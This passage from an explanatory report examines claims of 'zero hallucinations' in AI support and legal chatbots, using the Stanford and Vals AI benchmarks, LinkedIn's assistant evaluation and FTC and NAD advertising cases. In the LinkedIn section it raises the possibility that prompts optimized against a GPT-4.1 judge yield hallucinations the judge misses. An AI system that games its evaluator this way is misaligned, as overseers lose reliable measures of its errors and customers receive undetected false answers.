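Ijaz also argues that restricting the chatbot to verified documents makes fabrication "structurally impossible". That would be true of a system that can only send answers a person has written. But a language model given only verified documents can still write things that aren't in them.

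### Legal research tools and the vendors who stayed away

Lawyers were early buyers of tools advertised as free of hallucinations, because courts had punished some lawyers for citing cases that didn't exist. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Stanford researchers tested three of these tools, Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research from Thomson Reuters, along with the general model GPT-4. They wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them in advance so that nobody could drop inconvenient ones later. People checked every answer.

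An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a statement. Westlaw's tool hallucinated in about a third of its answers, nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. Only 42% of its answers were accurate, and about a quarter were neither accurate nor hallucinated. An advertisement that gave only the hallucination rate would leave out that quarter, which is also of little use to a lawyer.

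The questions were meant to expose weaknesses, so the rates probably overstate how often lawyers encountered hallucinations in ordinary work. But a single hallucination is enough to disprove a claim of "hallucination-free", and the researchers found dozens.

The tools and the models behind them have changed since 2024. *VLAIR* (2025), a more recent test by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, put 200 questions on American law to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and practicing lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. The three legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On the overall score, which also covered sources and presentation, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%.

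Incomplete answers lost points too, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that a fifth of the answers were fabricated. Vals AI thinks the lawyers scored lower partly because they tended to write shorter answers that left out elements the graders were looking for. The figures can't be compared with Stanford's, because the questions, scoring and products were all different.

The report is still a good model for describing a test. Law firms supplied the questions and the reference answers, and no vendor saw the questions beforehand. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it, and a third person checked every score of zero. Vals AI states that it threw out a faulty question and that at least one of the companies it tested is a customer.

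It also reports when the products failed to answer. The accuracy figures cover only the questions a product responded to. Midpage gave no response to 3 questions for technical reasons and couldn't find the right documents for 8 others. ChatGPT also couldn't find the right documents for 8 questions, but it sometimes said so and then answered from memory, which could earn partial credit. Such an answer may help a lawyer who will check it anyway, but under the furniture retailer's rules, an answer from memory about the retailer's terms would be a fabrication.

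The main weakness is the choice of participants. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's permission and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but then didn't want its results published. Vendors with poor results have the most reason to withdraw, so the published scores may be better than those of the whole market. None of the four products is from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, so the test can't show whether the tools that Stanford examined have improved.

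*Hallucination-Free?* describes the terms of use for legal AI systems as far more restrictive than those for other AI systems, which makes outside testing difficult. A company choosing a support chatbot should check whether the contract lets it test the product and publish the results.

### LinkedIn's result of less than 0.1%

Wang and colleagues at LinkedIn published much more about their method in August 2026. They compared their full support assistant with a plain RAG system and with two versions in which the model decides when to search. Each of the four systems answered the same 100 support conversations several times.

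| System | Answers with a hallucination | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 5.3% | 78.7% |
| Model decides when to search (ReAct) | 4.8% | 79.0% |
| Model decides when to search (OpenAI tools) | 6.2% | 75.0% |
| Full support assistant | under 0.1% | 87.8% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to rules that make the model rely on the retrieved articles rather than on what it learned in training. The completeness figures help their case because they show that the assistant didn't get its low rate by giving vague or partial replies.

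The paper doesn't give the number of repeated runs. With ten or fewer per conversation, a rate below 0.1% can only mean that the judge found nothing, because one faulty answer in 1,000 would already be 0.1%. Suppose, then, that the full system had no faults in 100 independent conversations. If its true rate were the same as plain RAG's, the chance of that would be

(1 − 0.053)^100 ≈ 0.4%

So luck is unlikely to explain the difference, but the test was too small to establish a rate as low as 0.1%. A hundred conversations without a hallucination are compatible with a rate of up to 2.95%, and repeated runs may hardly lower that bound. Wang and colleagues would need about 3,000 different conversations without a hallucination to show a rate below 0.1%. Their result supports the claim "clearly better than plain RAG, and probably below 3%".

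Both statements depend on the judge, the language model GPT-4.1. The team tested it by comparing its full evaluation with human labels on a separate set of 100 support chats, and the two matched 87% of the time. The human labels look careful because three trained reviewers worked without knowing which system had written each answer. They agreed on 92% and settled the rest by majority vote.

But the 87% agreement is for the whole evaluation, which covers relevance and completeness as well as grounding, so it doesn't measure what share of hallucinations the judge catches. If about 5% of those 100 chats contained a hallucination, the team had only about five examples to test this on. The judge could have missed all five and still agreed with the reviewers on nearly everything else. If the judge catches only 60% of hallucinations, the bound rises from 2.95% to about 4.9%.

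A more serious worry is that the assistant's instructions were optimized using a similar judge. LinkedIn's system generates many versions of its own instructions, scores them and keeps the best. GPT-4.1 also supplies those scores. The selected instructions may produce fewer hallucinations, or they may produce hallucinations that GPT-4.1 tends to miss. Wang and colleagues list their dependence on this judge as a limitation and suggest comparing it with open models. Having people read a few hundred of the full system's answers would be a more direct check.

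LinkedIn also tested the system on real customers for two weeks, with users assigned at random to the old assistant or the new one.

| Measure | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Product and technical questions resolved without a person | 33.7% | 42.7% |
| Cancellations completed without a person | 61.9% | 66.6% |
| Cases sent to the right human team | 38.2% | 68.8% |

The first row comes from more than 88,000 conversations, so the improvement is well established. None of the three measures is a count of hallucinations, and an invented answer would count as resolved under the first if the customer accepted it. The team also monitored customer satisfaction and thumbs-down ratings, and neither got worse. That makes a large increase in obvious errors unlikely, but customers can't give a false answer a bad rating for being false until they recognize that it is.

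The evidence would fully support the claim that, in 100 test conversations, an AI judge found hallucinations in 5.3% of plain RAG's answers and in under 0.1% of the new system's. A reader who sees only "under 0.1%" would reasonably take it as a forecast for live customers.

### What an advertiser has to be able to prove

In the United States, a company that advertises an accuracy figure is supposed to have evidence for it when it makes the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, applied this rule in 2025 to Workado, which advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. That April, the FTC announced that independent testing on general texts had found an accuracy of 53%, and its head of consumer protection compared the product to a coin toss.

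The gap probably arose from how the model was trained. Workado claimed to have developed the program with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing. A high score on one kind of text is weak evidence of accuracy on another. Similarly, a support assistant that does well on questions about returns may do badly on questions about fitters' qualifications.

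Workado settled without admitting the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order 3 to 0 in August 2025. Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines this as tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088. Workado also had to email its customers that the FTC said it lacked proof for its 98% claim.

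The order lists the records that Workado must keep, and most of them would be worth keeping for the furniture retailer too. They include the test plan and the reasons for choosing its measures, the test data and where it came from, and the steps taken to keep test material out of the training data. Workado must also be able to explain why the test data suits how people will use the product. It has to keep its preliminary statistical analyses, along with any complaints or studies that contradict its claims. A company that kept these records would have trouble hiding that it had repeated a test until it got a clean result.

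Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to also require independent testing. The agency agreed that evidence can include such tests but declined to require them because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient. So even under this order, Workado may test its own product if the testing is good enough.

The Workado case doesn't mean the FTC will check every accuracy claim. According to *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, the agency has largely stopped acting against AI companies over what their products can do. The FTC reopened and set aside its own final order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that generated detailed reviews. It has done this only one or two other times in the past two decades, according to the article. State officials can still act, as Texas did against Pieces.

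The advertising industry also polices itself, through the National Advertising Division (NAD). *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (Mon, 2026), an article by a lawyer, describes the NAD's inquiry into Kami Vision, which sold a camera that detects when someone falls. The company had promised "99% accuracy, meaning no more false alerts", but 99% accuracy does not rule out false alerts. If the camera wrongly raises the alarm at 1% of harmless movements, a person who bends down or sits 100 times a day will cause about one false alert daily. Kami Vision withdrew the claims and told the NAD that it no longer marketed the product, so the NAD did not rule on whether they were true. This was the fourth inquiry into AI claims that the NAD had opened on its own initiative within 12 months.

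In August 2026, the NAD ruled on advertising by SafelyYou, which sells a system for preventing falls in homes for older people. According to Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, the NAD rejected the claims that the system was "proven to reduce falls" and "industry-leading". It accepted the more specific claim that the system reduces falls by 40% and emergency room visits by 80% "in the senior living communities we serve", because SafelyYou had limited it to the places its data came from. The phrases "In October 2026" and "randomly chosen answers" likewise limit the retailer's claim to the data behind it.

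### Zero as a goal and zero as a result

There is a reasonable case for aiming at zero. CustomGPT.ai compares preventing hallucinations to security and website uptime, where even 97% isn't good enough. At 97%, a chatbot would get 30,000 of a million answers wrong. A team aiming for zero will look for the cause of each fabrication, while a team that allows 1 in 1,000 may stop looking once it is under the limit. Vendors such as FlowX.AI, which promises "zero hallucination, by construction" from its layered design, can also argue that the phrase describes their goal.

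Even with a minimum for coverage, a goal of zero fabrications may lead staff who will be blamed for any fabrication to find reasons to classify one as something else. Written definitions and reviewers who don't work on the assistant reduce this risk.

Buyers are unlikely to read "zero hallucinations" as a goal when it appears next to customer numbers and savings. The closest evidence comes from advertising decisions on similar words. *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True* describes a smart refrigerator whose maker promised that owners would "always know" what was inside. It recognized 37 foods, and only if they were in the main compartment and unpackaged or in clear containers. The NAD considered that words such as "always" imply there are no important limitations; "zero" is at least as absolute.

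A buyer who believes a claim of zero fabrications may skip the precautions that would catch an error, such as a checker, weekly reviews or an easy way to reach a person. The vendor also has less reason to look for fabrications, since any it finds would contradict its own advertising. Both effects make false answers more likely to reach customers and go unnoticed, which is a stronger objection to the claim than its inaccuracy.

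A company can keep zero as an internal goal but should advertise what it measured. "We found none in 4,680 answers" states what the company found in October, and a reader can work out what that proves. A company whose assistant can only send approved answers can also make a claim about its design, as long as it names the error that the design excludes. "Our staff wrote every answer our assistant sends" is accurate and easy to verify. "Zero hallucinations" would hide the remaining risk that a customer gets an approved answer to a different question.

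If a vendor insists that its fabrication rate is zero, the retailer can ask for a contract clause that makes the vendor pay for every confirmed fabrication. The retailer may learn more from the vendor's reaction to this proposal than from its website, because the clause costs the vendor nothing if the claim is true. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a payment of £40 per fabrication would cost the vendor up to £40,000 a year on a million answers.
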